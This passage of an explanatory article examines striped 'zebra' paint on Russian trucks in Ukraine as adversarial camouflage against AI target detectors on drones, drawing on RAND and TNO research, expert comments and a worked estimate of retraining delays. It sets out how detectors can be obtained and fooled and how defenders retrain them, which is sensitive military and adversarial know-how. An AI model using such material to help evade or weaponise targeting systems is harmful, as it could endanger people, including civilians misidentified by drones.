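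An opponent might still obtain the detector. *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, a 2024 paper by van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf from TNO in the Netherlands, lists an insider, cyber theft and captured hardware as possible routes. They think military security makes success unlikely. That is less reassuring for small drones that carry their detectors on board, because a drone that crashes in enemy-held territory may give the opponent a copy. If the drone uses a public model, the opponent can download a similar one.

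The argument about size depends on distance. In RAND's scenario, an aircraft flies at 25,000 feet, as much as 250 km from its target, and a patch might have to be as big as a football field to work from there. In the researchers' Jeep test, patches sometimes made a detector split the vehicle into two objects at about 30 metres, but not from higher up. A small attack drone comes much closer than that aircraft. RAND's claim that a moving vehicle couldn't use paint over its whole body went beyond the experiment, which tested patches.

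The argument about sensors holds for an air force that can combine cameras, radar and intercepted signals, but it is weaker for a cheap drone, which may have only one or two cameras.

### Striped trucks in Ukraine

Russian bloggers began reporting trucks with dazzle paint in late May 2026. According to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), one blogger described the paint as protection against the Hornet, an American-made drone that Ukraine uses against supply convoys. The Hornet's software helps guide it in the last phase of flight. Newdick thinks the paint is meant to defeat autonomous search, which comes before that phase.

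The two explanations imply different chances that the paint will work. During a search, the software has to recognise a truck, and unfamiliar paint could prevent that. Once an operator has chosen the truck, the software may only need to follow it, and bold stripes could make that easier.

The evidence that the paint works is indirect. These reports contain photographs and expert opinion, but no counts of the striped and plain trucks that drones have found or hit. Newdick points to a precedent from 2023, when Russia laid tyres on the wings of its bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, later said tyres on the wings made it hard for many computer vision models to identify a plane. Random noise also made cars harder to detect in simulation, so the stripes plausibly have some effect.

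A Russian blogger quoted by Modern Ghana thought the paint was unlikely to affect modern algorithms. Branka Marijan, a Canadian researcher, said in the same report that the paint would offer very little protection if drones relied mainly on thermal cameras. Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) noted in July that people still flew battlefield drones remotely, and a person can easily spot a striped truck.

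Even experts who think the stripes can confuse software expect them to work only for a short time. Todd Humphreys, of the University of Texas's Radionavigation Laboratory, said that Ukraine would need to retrain its software on thousands of images of painted vehicles, and that Russia could then change the paint and start the cycle again. Chapple reports in *Zebra Trucks* that AI experts expect the same of any vivid pattern.

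Retraining the detector could turn the paint into a disadvantage. Newdick points out that nothing else on the battlefield looks like these trucks, so Ukraine could train drones to detect the stripes. But Marijan warns that software trained too heavily on one pattern might also react to a logo on a civilian vehicle. If a drone attacks without a person checking the target, that mistake could kill civilians.

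### How long does a pattern stay useful?

The RAND researchers divide the response to an attack into stages. Developing a fix takes days to weeks. Installing new software takes hours, while training people takes weeks. The researchers give no fixed time for noticing the attack, because that depends on luck and how often people check.

The delay can matter even if the fix works. Suppose Ukraine took 5 days to notice a new pattern, 10 to collect images and retrain, and 1 to update its drones. If Russian trucks made 100 trips a day and the paint lowered the share that drones found from 20% to 15%, the paint would prevent 80 detections in those 16 days. Marijan similarly sees the stripes as a way to gain small advantages in a war of attrition and force the other side to spend resources adapting.

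An army could gain more by keeping a pattern secret until an important operation. Pro-Russian bloggers, however, published pictures of the striped trucks within days, which gave Ukraine examples for retraining detectors.

Who gains from each cycle also depends on how long repainting takes. The film for the Peugeot took about a week to print and fit, while a crew with brushes and white paint could probably stripe a truck in a few hours. Crude stripes may therefore work better than an optimised wrap in this kind of contest, even if each version fools the detector less often.

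The operator can shorten the cycle by preparing the detector for unfamiliar paint in general. ARMOR used random noise in training, with no examples of the patches it was later tested against. A simulator could similarly produce images of trucks in thousands of random patterns before any appeared at the front. If that worked for whole vehicles, painting new stripes would help an army very little. It would have to go back to optimised patterns, which require a good deal of knowledge about the detector.
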